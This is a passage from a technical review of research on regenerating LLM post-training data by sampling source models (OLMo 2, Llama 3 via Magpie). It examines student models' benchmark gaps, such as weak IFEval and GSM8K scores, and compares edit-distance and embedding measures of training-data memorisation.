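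$$\frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $p$ = 3.2% and $\tau$ = 0.7, this is about 0.8%, a quarter of the original rate. Barbero and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which avoids the problem, but preference tuning and reinforcement learning can sharpen a model's probabilities in a similar way before sampling.

The shortfall may have been less severe than this, with the true value of $r$ well above a tenth. The "rare" data make up 3.2% of the mixture, and each template appears about 1,200 times on average, which gives the model plenty of chances to learn it. If the source was the final OLMo 2 model, it was also trained on prompts with checkable requirements during reinforcement learning.

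### Short answers, broken answers and an unsuitable filter

The extracted examples are shorter than the originals, at roughly 910 tokens each against 1,380. A student that learns to write short answers will miss demands for a minimum length. Length demands are already hard to meet. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the preference-tuned Tülu 3 8B met 68.6% of them, compared with 79% to 94% in the three other IFEval categories they list. But length is only one of IFEval's nine categories, so short answers could explain part of the student's loss but hardly all of it.

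Another possibility is that the samples contain enough prompts with constraints, but the answers break them. A student trained on such examples learns to ignore constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints each and checked the answers with a program. The share of answers that met every constraint was 26% for Qwen-72B, 21% for Llama 3.1 405B, 15% for Tülu 3 70B, 10% for Yi-34B-Chat and 6% for Llama 3 8B. These prompts are harder than IFEval's, which have at most three constraints, but the results show that answers from a capable model can be poor training material.

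*Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, across a series of automated fine-tuning runs scored on IFEval, unchecked SFT data was associated with weaker learning of constraints, particularly when violations were common in the data. The paper notes that this observation comes from its own runs and may not carry over to other tasks.

Broken answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap either. The original constraint examples must contain some, because GPT-4o wrote them, and Lambert and colleagues measured a slightly later version of GPT-4o at 84.8 on IFEval. The possible source models for the extracted data scored between 66.9 (the 7B SFT checkpoint) and 82.6 (the final 13B model). If the student had learned to meet demands as often as its source did, it would have scored at least in the high 60s, but it scored 50.3. Broken answers alone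 could account for that score if the source's self-written prompts were unusually hard, but nothing in the published results suggests they were.

The "basic filtering" by a language model probably missed broken answers. A language model can judge whether an answer is sensible and complete, but a program is better suited to counting its words or checking every letter's case. *VerIF* (2025) measured how much the program contributes when the checks serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. With both a program and a language model checking the answers, the trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval. Without the program it scored 76.2, and without the language model 74.7. A reward affects training more directly than a filter does, so the 8-point drop without the program is only a rough guide to how much an unsuitable filter would lower the score in SFT.

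A filter can also hurt by rejecting good examples. An answer written entirely in capitals, or one that repeats the user's request before responding, looks like a mistake to a reader who overlooks the instruction asking for it. Rejecting such answers lowers $k$ in the formula above for the examples that are already scarce.

Several of these explanations may be true at once. A scarcity of constraint prompts is the most plausible main cause because an ablation directly supports it, with an effect of the right size, while each of the others seems too weak to produce a 16-point gap by itself. The case remains circumstantial until someone counts the constraint prompts in the extracted data.

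### Adding data

If scarcity is the problem, IFEval scores should depend on how many relevant examples a model sees. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) tested five ways of selecting the best 10% of an instruction dataset, using two datasets and two base models. On most benchmarks, the selected 10% matched or beat the full dataset. Their own method, for example, raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score from 47.5 to 55.2 on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. On IFEval, however, the full dataset scored higher in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 6.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4 (48.8 against 42.4 for the best selection) and by roughly 1 to 3.4 points in the others.

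Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on the amount of data than on careful selection. Neither of their datasets targets IFEval, and none of the selection methods favored examples with checkable instructions, so keeping only a tenth of the data probably removed most of the few relevant examples. Their result therefore fits the scarcity explanation if "amount" means the amount of relevant data. The total number of examples is not enough, since the extracted OLMo 2 dataset had almost as many as the original and still produced a low score.

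*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that model-written examples can teach a model to meet these demands. IFEval has no training set, so the researchers made one.

1. They took about 15,000 IFEval-style prompts that the Tülu team had published for reinforcement learning. These came without answers.
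2. They had Olmo 3 32B Thinking, a model that had itself trained on these prompts, write ten answers to each.
3. They kept only the correct answers and removed duplicates. About 37,000 of the 150,000 remained.

With these data, the best result Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B was 68.5% on IFEval. That is close to the OLMo 2 baseline of 66.2%, although the base models and possibly the scoring differ. Verified answers regenerated by another model are evidently good enough. But the researchers started with suitable prompts, which sampling from a bare chat template may fail to provide, so their experiment leaves open whether the prompts can be regenerated too.

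The same paper offers a possible reason why the student lost so much on IFEval and nothing on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information a base model needs to perform well on a task by searching for the shortest program that adapts the model to it. The program's length includes any compressed training data or extra weights it uses. Pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best IFEval score. These figures are upper bounds, since a shorter program might exist. Still, they suggest that a base model is further from doing well on IFEval than from solving grade-school maths, so gaps in the post-training data would show up on IFEval first.

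The prompts are easy to make without access to the original data. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public SFT dataset and added demands from templates, both IFEval's own and 29 new ones. They then trained models on these prompts using reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. An OLMo 2 base model trained this way scored 70.4 on IFEval, higher than Barbero and colleagues' baseline, which used the original SFT data. However, training on demands alone does not produce a useful assistant. A Qwen2.5 7B base model trained this way scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

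Someone copying a model would therefore want to add constraint examples to a broad dataset. One run in *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the broad data should stay in. An AI agent had up to 100 hours to improve Qwen3.5-4B-Base on IFEval. It began with 29,900 of the Tülu persona examples, then added two other instruction sets for a total of 69,900. Next it tried about 23,400 new program-checked examples aimed at the remaining errors, mixed with only 13,000 older ones, but this attempt failed. The agent returned to the previous checkpoint and trained on the full 69,900 examples plus about 23,750 checked ones. It built its later models on this version, which under the system's rules means that the score had improved. The evidence is thin, because the agent judged progress on only 82 prompts and the failed attempt also used half the learning rate.

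A student's poor IFEval score is little reassurance to a developer that wants to keep its data secret, because a competitor can probably close this gap with data unrelated to the source model. The 25 templates are public, and so is a large set of examples written for them. Requirements that appear in the developer's private data but in no public benchmark would be harder to replace, because the competitor would not know they were missing.

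### An experiment that would decide

The easiest test for someone with the 930,000 extracted examples would be to search the prompts for IFEval's 25 types of instruction and run the benchmark's checking programs on the answers. The search would show how rare each type is, and the programs would show how many answers break the constraints in their prompts. Repeating both on the unfiltered samples would show what Gemini removed.

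Retraining could then separate the causes. Each student below would start from the OLMo 2 7B base model and use the same settings as before.

| Training data | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Original data without the 29,980 constraint examples | A score near 50 would confirm that losing this set alone is enough |
| Original data, cut to match the extracted examples in length | A large fall would implicate short answers |
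| Extracted data plus the 29,980 original constraint examples | A score near 66 would show that the rest of the extracted data is adequate |
| Extracted data plus the same 29,980 prompts, with unchecked answers from the source model | A score near 66 would mean that only the prompts were missing |
| The same, but keeping only answers that pass a program's check | A clear gain over the previous student would implicate broken answers |

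With 541 prompts, the difference between two students' scores has a standard error of about 3 points. One run of each student would be enough to detect effects close to 16 points, but the last two students may differ by much less, so comparing them would take several runs with different seeds. Reporting scores for each template would also help, because short answers should mainly lower scores on the length templates, while scarcity should lower scores most on the templates with the fewest extracted examples.

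All of these students should also be evaluated on IFBench, whose templates do not appear in the constraint set. If the extracted-data student and the baseline score about the same there, the 16-point gap reflects training on IFEval's particular constraints. If the extracted-data student also scores lower on IFBench, the extracted data have lost something more general about following instructions.

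## Retraining when the original data are secret: Magpie and Llama 3

Meta published the weights of Llama 3 but not its post-training data. Barbero and colleagues could train a baseline on the original data for OLMo 2, but outsiders can't do that for Llama 3, so they can only compare a copy with Meta's finished model. Xu and colleagues did this in 2024 with Magpie, the sampling method that starts from a bare chat template. They wanted to give researchers a good public instruction dataset, not to recover Meta's, but an experiment to recover it would be much the same. Their student did about as well as Meta's assistant when another model judged answers to open-ended requests, but scored about 20 points lower on school maths.

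### How Magpie builds a dataset

Magpie has the model write an instruction and then answer it. For the instructions, Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 1.0 and 1.25, because higher temperatures made the instructions more varied and difficult, though slightly lower in quality. For the answers, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reasoning that this token is more likely to come from the training data.

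Magpie collected 3 million examples from Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1 million from Llama 3 70B Instruct, for $1.10 or less per thousand. More than half of the 70B model's instructions were requests for information. The next most common were creative writing, requests for advice, planning and maths.

The filters use several labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct rates how clear and how difficult each instruction is, embeddings identify near-duplicates, and a reward model (a model trained to predict how much people would like an answer) scores each answer. Some filters also require the answer to score higher than one from the base model. Most of the filters then keep only the longest answers, usually 300,000. Other researchers have reused the labels. For example, *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied them to two public post-training collections, Tülu and SmolTalk, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

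### Llama 3 8B against Meta's own version

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered examples, using SFT alone. Meta trained Llama 3 8B Instruct from the same base model, but used more than 10 million examples and added preference tuning.

Two of the benchmarks below, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use a GPT model as judge, and their scores are the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder requests and answers from an older GPT-4, and its scores are not adjusted for response length. All the models in the table have the same base model.

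| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 66.0 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 | 66.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9 | 8.2 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| Magpie, from Llama 3 8B Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 | 64.5 |
| Magpie, from Llama 3 70B Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 | 64.3 |
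| The same plus reasoning examples | 450,000 | not reported | not reported | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Meta's own data (the official model) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 | 67.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, neither Magpie student differs clearly from Meta's model, since each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In the judge's direct comparisons with Meta's model, the students won 49% and 52% of the time after adjustment for length. On Arena-Hard, the student trained on the 8B model's data is 5.7 points behind Meta's model, which is probably more than chance, while the other student's gap of 1.7 points could easily be noise. Both students score far below Meta's model on GSM8K.

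To calculate the recovered share, we use base-model scores from a later retest. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the Llama 3 8B base model at 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.3 on Arena-Hard. With these baselines, the data from the 8B model recover 99% of Meta's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 72% on Arena-Hard. However, Magpie data taught the base model almost no maths. In the same tests, training on 100,000 examples raised its GSM8K score from 56.2 to only 57.4 and lowered its score on the harder problems in MATH from 19.6 to 16.1.

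Meta used its 10 million examples to train the model that wrote the 300,000, so someone without a finished model to sample from would still need the original collection or something like it.

### Copying the 8B model or distilling the 70B model

Only the data from Llama 3 8B Instruct test whether a model can be reproduced from its own outputs. Training on outputs from the 70B model is distillation from a stronger model, and the student's better scores could come from answers that are better than the 8B model can write.

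Xu and colleagues say that data from the 70B model consistently produces better student models. This is true of the filtered data, but not of the first 300,000 unfiltered examples from each source.

| Source | Filtered? | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | No | 21.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Yes | 25.1 | 18.9 |

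Without filtering, using a source model almost nine times larger made no measurable difference. Filtering helped only the data from the 70B model, perhaps because the smaller model's pool contained fewer excellent answers.

The first row is also the least confounded copying result in this literature, because no stronger model corrected the examples, no reward model selected them, and the source and student are the same size. The student scored within a point of Meta's model on AlpacaEval 2. In the OLMo 2 experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 processed the samples to an unknown extent.

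Filtering the data mattered more than which filter was used. Six filters applied to the 70B model's data gave length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores between 23.2 and 25.2 and Arena-Hard scores between 17.9 and 18.9. Two of the filters differ only in that one has a final step that drops the shortest answers, about a tenth of the total. Dropping them raised the share of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons won from 25.1% to 26.5%, but raised the length-adjusted score by only 0.3 points. The filter with the highest unadjusted score, 29.5%, had looser quality requirements and so could choose the longest answers from a larger pool.

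On GSM8K, the student trained on the 8B model's data scored 52.2, and the one trained on the 70B model's data scored 47.9. This may be because the filter for the 8B model's data accepted only instructions of at least medium difficulty, which may have left more maths in the set. The filter for the 70B model's data had no such requirement.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen base models on the 70B model's data and compared them with Alibaba's chat versions. The first two columns below are length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last two are the percentages of direct comparisons the student won.

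| Base model | Official chat model | Student | Student's wins, unadjusted | Student's wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 66.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 5.9 | 9.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14.8 | 15.1 | 58.5 | 46.3 |

Magpie concludes that its students outperform the official models, but this is clear only for the 4B model. The 7B student wins most comparisons before the adjustment and loses most after it. Because a Llama model wrote the data, these results do not show how much of Alibaba's post-training could be regenerated from a Qwen model.

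### Conversations with real people

The Magpie students easily beat models trained on ShareGPT and WildChat on both judged benchmarks. Both datasets contain conversations in which people wrote the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the answers, although Xu and colleagues describe the datasets as human-written. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the prompts and the model that answered them.

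Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the model answering them. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 100,000 Magpie instructions and 100,000 instructions from existing datasets, some of them written by people, then trained Llama 3 8B on each set.

| Instructions | Answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 23.6 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
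| Magpie | GPT-4o-mini | 32.6 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Existing datasets | GPT-4o-mini | 30.4 | 28.0 | 43.3 |

When the same model answers the questions in each dataset, Magpie's lead shrinks to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and disappears on Arena-Hard, and it falls 6.5 points behind on IFEval. Most of its advantage over collections of real conversations therefore seems to come from newer and better answers. For general chat, Magpie's questions are about as good as those in existing datasets, but they are worse for teaching a model to follow exact instructions.

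A poor method of writing the instructions can still hurt the student. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to create 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct, an older method that shows a model some seed tasks and asks for more. A student trained on these examples scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while one trained on 100,000 Magpie examples from the same model scored 20.2. They found that the Self-Instruct examples closely followed the patterns of the seed tasks.

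### Why the gap depends on the benchmark

A judge model compares whole answers, so its verdicts depend on tone, layout, thoroughness and length as well as correctness. The student learns something about these qualities from every answer in the training set, whatever the subject. A few hundred thousand answers about travel plans and short stories are therefore enough to make the student write like the model that produced them.

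In the table above, new answers to the same Magpie instructions doubled the Arena-Hard score but raised IFEval by only 3 points. New answers can also lower scores. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B Instruct answer the instructions sampled from Llama 3 8B, the student's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.7 to 15.0, although they consider the two models about equally capable. That is a loss of a third, though they call it a slight degradation and conclude that the choice of answering model matters little. The Arena-Hard score fell by only 1.2 points.

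Preference tuning changes the style of answers a great deal, and a student model can pick up its effects through SFT alone. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Olmo 3 7B answer the same 250,000 real user prompts, then fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set of answers. One version of Olmo had been through SFT only, and the final version had also been through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The student of the SFT-only version scored 28.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the student of the final version scored 41.0.

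This helps explain how the Magpie students matched Meta's model without preference tuning, since they learned from the answers of a model that had already been preference-tuned. It also supports the suspicion that the OLMo 2 student improved on some benchmarks because its source model had been trained beyond SFT.

A high score on a judged benchmark may also be weak evidence that a student closely reproduces its source. Xu and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 100,000 instructions, had a reward model choose the best and worst, and trained their student to prefer the best. With data from the 8B model, this preference tuning raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 22.7 to 45.5, about twice the score of Meta's model. If a little additional training can double the score, matching the official model on this benchmark is not difficult.

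Each problem in the maths benchmark GSM8K has one correct answer, so a friendly tone doesn't raise the score. A student model needs to see worked solutions, and random sampling from Llama 3 produces few of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak scores to the small proportion of reasoning examples, and tested this by adding 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning. To generate these, they put a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's turn) ahead of the bare template, saying, for instance, that the assistant helps with maths. The GSM8K score rose from 47.9 to 63.1, closing 64% of the gap to Meta's model.

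The remaining 8.6 points may be due to the lack of later training stages, or to data that even targeted sampling misses. Some of the improvement may also come from a better teacher, because the method also works with specialist maths models and the paper does not name the model that wrote the added examples.

Someone copying a model doesn't need access to it to get this kind of data. Fine-tuning on OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of public datasets, gave a GSM8K score of 67.0, higher than with any of the Magpie sets, but an AlpacaEval 2 score of only 12.9.

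Both the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 students seem to fall behind on skills that rarely appear in text the source model generates unprompted. Samples from Llama 3 consisted mainly of everyday questions. Maths made up more than a third of OLMo 2's original SFT mixture, and the base model was already good at school maths, so its samples probably contained plenty of maths. This difference may explain why the OLMo 2 student gained on GSM8K and lost on IFEval, which appears to contradict the Llama 3 result.

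Refusals may be another such case. Fewer than 1% of the Magpie examples were potentially harmful, so the student's training data contained few dangerous requests and few refusals. The filter's reward threshold is also meant to remove low-quality answers, and Xu and colleagues count refusals as low-quality. The student trained on the 70B model's data refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help, while Meta's model refused 93%. The rates on openly harmful requests were 80% and 85%.

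### Retests from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers trained a model on Magpie data as a comparison for other work. Besides those by Jiang and colleagues and Ichinose and colleagues, they include *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), which built a larger instruction dataset, and *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026), which used a Magpie-trained Llama 3.1 8B as a starting point for a faster text generation method.

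| Test | Base model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 | not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 14.0 | 57.4 | 33.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 22.6 | 68.7 | not tested |
| Ichinose and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* | Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 69.5 | 55.1 |

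The AlpacaEval 2 result holds up well, with four groups finding scores between 23.6 and 28.0. Li and colleagues measured Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 20.9, below their Magpie student. But Magpie no longer leads, as Ichinose and colleagues got 40.7 by training on real user prompts answered by Google's Gemma 2 27B. The same kind of prompts answered by Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model, gave only 27.8, so a bigger teacher doesn't necessarily give a higher judged score. Many AlpacaEval 2 prompts also appear among the user prompts, but after the researchers removed the overlap and cut every dataset to 80,000 examples, the Gemma set still led Magpie by 37.5 to 25.2.

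On IFEval, Jiang's team averaged five training runs per dataset and used the strict score. The model trained on Magpie scored 33.8, about twice the base model's 16.3 but below the models trained on ShareGPT (38.5), WildChat (39.5) and OpenHermes 2.5 (38.8). The difference is smaller when each demand in a prompt is scored separately, with Magpie at 43.1, ShareGPT at 42.3 and WildChat at 45.7. The Magpie model thus meets about as many demands as the other two, but is less likely to meet every demand in a prompt.

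The Llama 3.1 student did better on IFEval, scoring 55.1, but Lambert and colleagues measured Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 80.6. The two tests may have used different scoring rules. Meta's model also had further training after SFT, which could explain some of the 25-point gap but probably not all of it, since the stages after SFT in Tülu 3 added about 10 points.

It is harder to judge whether the maths gap has closed, because Li and colleagues report two different sets of scores for Meta's model. In one table it scores 67.8 on GSM8K and 22.3 on MATH, nearly level with the Magpie student's 68.7 and 21.6. In another it scores 55.2 and 15.6. The row for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the team's own dataset also has the same scores on four of six benchmarks as a Mistral 7B model elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that some numbers were misplaced.

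*Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* reports a score of 69.5, which makes it more plausible that Magpie-trained versions of Llama 3.1 reach the high 60s. That is well above the original students' scores, but the paper's excerpted comparison includes no official model tested the same way. Newer Magpie releases also come from newer source models, so the data may have changed along with the base model.

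Every retest with a known source used data from a 70B model. Nobody in this group repeated the experiment that matters most for copying, in which the source and the student are the same size.

### What developers add to Magpie data

Developers who build on Magpie now usually add data to fill its gaps. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a family of small open models whose developers started with a Magpie-style dataset and added examples of constrained instructions, summarising and rewriting, which further improved IFEval scores. For maths, they used examples from two public datasets instead of general sampling.

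Targeted sampling can produce the missing type of prompt, but most of the raw output had to be discarded. To make the constraint examples, the team used Magpie's method with a system prompt asking for detailed constraints, and had Qwen2.5 72B Instruct write 550,000 instructions and answers. After they removed contradictory demands and incorrect answers, 56,300 remained, about one in ten. They then removed every example that shared a run of ten words with an IFEval prompt, which eliminated more than a third of those and left 36,000.

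The finished 1.7B model, which also had preference tuning, scored 56.7 on IFEval, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct at 47.4. It scored lower than the Qwen model on GSM8K, 48.8 to 63.3.

*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes Smoltalk-Chinese, a dataset built with the same approach. It covers the 11 task categories of an earlier Magpie dataset and adds seven more, including format constraints. Its developers sampled at a temperature of 1.2 for variety, then used a small Qwen model to score the first question of each conversation and kept about 70,000 examples. This filter checks whether a question is clear and coherent, but not whether the answer follows the requested format.

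## Is the extracted text the original training data? Evidence from matching

Finding out whether sampled text repeats the developer's data requires comparing the texts, because equal benchmark scores cannot show it. Xu and colleagues suspected that some of their Llama 3 samples came from Meta's training data, but couldn't check. Barbero and colleagues could check for OLMo 2. They compared samples from the 13B model with its SFT data and found many close matches, some almost word for word. How much this proves depends on what counts as close and on what the model would have written without seeing the matching example.

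### Edit distance and embeddings

The traditional measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Barbero and colleagues counted a sample as memorised if it scored above 0.90 on this measure against at least one training example, a rule of thumb they took from Google's report on Gemini 2.5.

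Their preferred measure uses embeddings, the numerical summaries of meaning mentioned earlier. Each one is a vector, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. They joined each training question to its answer, removed the special tokens, and had Google's gemini-embedding-001 produce a vector $e(x)$ of length 1 for the result. They did the same for every sample. A sample $g$ then gets the score of its closest example in the training set $D$:

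$$\text{match}(g) = \max_{x \in D}\; e(g)\cdot e(x)$$

They read pairs at various scores and chose 0.95 as the threshold by hand. They call anything above it "approximate semantic memorisation".

One of their examples shows how far the two measures can disagree. OLMo 2 13B wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$. A training example asks the same question in the same words and has the same correct option. The pair scores 0.986 by embedding and 0.699 by edit distance, so the sample counts as memorised only by the embedding measure.

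The changed answer options explain only a little of the low edit score, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to them because four of the five differ. Each text is roughly 230 characters long, so a similarity of 0.699 means about 70 edits, and the changed options need only about a dozen. Most of the other edits come from the wording around the problem. For example, the working in the training example is introduced with "Random thoughts", while the sample gives the answer first and then an explanation.

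Edit distance also penalises any difference in length. Turning a short text into a longer one takes at least as many insertions as there are extra characters, so the similarity cannot exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. If a sample copies a training question exactly but is half as long because it leaves out the worked solution, it can score at most 0.5. For example, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan with small changes and gave only the answer, while the training example also had five options and a calculation. The pair scored 0.97 by embedding, but no training example scored above 0.43 by edit distance.

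### The tenfold undercount

In 100,000 samples from OLMo 2 13B, Barbero and colleagues found that a negligible share scored above the edit-distance threshold. They then drew a million samples, scored them with embeddings, and found that far more passed. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten. They show both results as histograms but don't give the two percentages behind this estimate.

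The factor depends on two thresholds that nobody has calibrated against each other. Raising the embedding threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 or lowering the edit threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 would shrink it. The factor measures how much broader one definition of a match is than the other, rather than how many copies a string search missed.

Other evidence suggests that string methods miss many matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same task as a benchmark problem in different words. They then ran the filters that developers use to remove benchmark problems from training data. Together, the filters caught 11% of these duplicates for CodeForces (competitive programming) and 0.6% for MBPP (short Python exercises).

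Full-text edit distance is a weak string-matching method, however. The team that built the Tülu 3 data, which OLMo 2 also uses, tried embeddings when checking its training prompts for benchmark questions, but found it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts that were merely similar. It instead searched the prompts alone for runs of eight tokens shared with a benchmark question, and flagged a pair if these runs covered more than half of the question. This method also caught maths problems in which only the numbers differed. It would very probably flag the arithmetic and loan questions above, because both repeat long stretches of the training question. Barbero and colleagues did not try it, so we don't know how many of their embedding matches a better string method would also find.

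### How close is 0.95?

Barbero and colleagues print pairs at a range of embedding scores, which gives a better idea of the scale than the threshold does.

| Score | What the model wrote | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of saris after two discounts, with a wrong answer | The same question, with the right answer |
| 0.97 | The loan question, with the answer alone | Almost the same question, with options and working |
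| 0.95 | Five short equations with solutions | Different equations in the same layout |
| 0.94 | How many friends shared a pizza of 16 slices | How many friends shared a pizza of 24 slices |
| 0.90 | The cost of renting a car for a week, with a mileage fee | A photographer's bill for a rental car, insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | The number of days between two dates in a class project | The hours a professor needs to mark projects |
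| 0.80 | Who is the main character of a film? | A request for a story about a character's self-discovery |
| 0.75 | Which musical contains "September Song"? | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns"? |

Texts with almost nothing in common still score 0.75 or 0.80, so only a narrow part of the scale is useful. The ranking near the threshold is also debatable. The pizza problem has the same structure as its match but does not count as memorised. The equations do, although they share only their layout with their match, including a row of plus signs. All five of the model's solutions to its equations are correct. A model that had learned to write and solve simple equations in this format would produce the same text without recalling any particular example.

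In the top row, the model's answer to the sari problem is wrong and the training answer is right, but the match score is 0.98. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a sample is fit to train on.

The paper's only comparison group is text generated without the chat template. Its closest matches in the training data had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for text generated with the template. On average, text generated without the template scores about as high as the pair of class-project problems, and text generated with it scores about as high as the two car-rental problems. The typical sample generated with the template is not a near-copy, though many samples at the top of the range could be, given an average of 0.892.

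Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often items with close embeddings are real duplicates. They took pairs from the closest 0.1% for each benchmark problem and had a language model judge whether the training item posed the same task. The share judged to be duplicates was near zero at the lowest similarities and 60–85% above a similarity of 0.8, so even in the closest group, at least 15% of pairs were false matches by the model's count. They used a different embedding model, so their 0.8 has no fixed equivalent on the scale above. Nobody has done a similar count for the OLMo 2 samples.

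If a text really duplicates another, rewording it does little to reduce its value for training. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the problems of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, using either exact copies or rewritten versions. Accuracy rose by about 20 points in both cases. This supports the main reason for using embeddings, which is that a competitor doesn't need the original words to get useful training data.

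### Coverage

Matching can also run in the other direction. For each training example $x$, coverage takes the best score among all the samples $G$:

$$\text{coverage}(x) = \max_{g \in G}\; e(g)\cdot e(x)$$

The share of samples that match a training example is different from the share of training examples that appear in the samples. If a model endlessly repeated the same 1,000 training examples, every sample would match exactly, but the samples would cover only about 0.1% of OLMo 2's 939,000 examples. A developer needs the second measure, coverage, to know how much of a secret collection has leaked.

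Barbero and colleagues plot how much of the SFT data their million samples cover, but they give no overall percentage. Examples tended to be covered better if there were related examples elsewhere in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found a similar effect of repetition in Olmo 3. Given the opening of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.2% of attempts if the passage occurred once in the training data, 0.9% if it occurred two to nine times and 2.8% if it occurred at least ten times. The 0.2% figure comes from only 86 passages.

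Coverage can only rise as the number of samples grows, and part of that rise is due to chance. Among a million samples, at least one will be fairly similar to almost any ordinary maths problem, including problems that were not in the training data.

### Remembering instructions that the loss ignores

The samples contain training questions almost word for word, even though SFT usually masks the question in the loss. Barbero and colleagues suggest that training on the answer can accidentally make the question more likely, and they derive the condition under which this would happen.

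Take a question $Q$ with answer $A$, and a model with parameters $\theta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q;\theta)$$

If the step is small, the change in the question's log-probability is approximately the step multiplied by that quantity's own gradient (a first-order Taylor expansion):

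$$\log P(Q;\theta') \approx \log P(Q;\theta) + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q;\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log P(Q;\theta)$$

The learning rate is positive, so the question becomes more likely exactly when the inner product of the two gradients is positive. This means the update that makes the answer more likely must point at least partly in the same direction as the update that would make the question more likely. This is plausible for a maths problem whose solution repeats the names and numbers in the question. Barbero and colleagues call the argument speculation and report no measurements of these gradients.

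The derivation gives the same condition if the training question $Q$ is replaced with a similar question $Q'$ that the model never saw, and the inner product may well be positive there too. The argument can therefore explain why a model starts to write questions like its training questions. For it to explain why the model recalls one particular question, the inner product would have to be larger for that question than for similar unseen ones.

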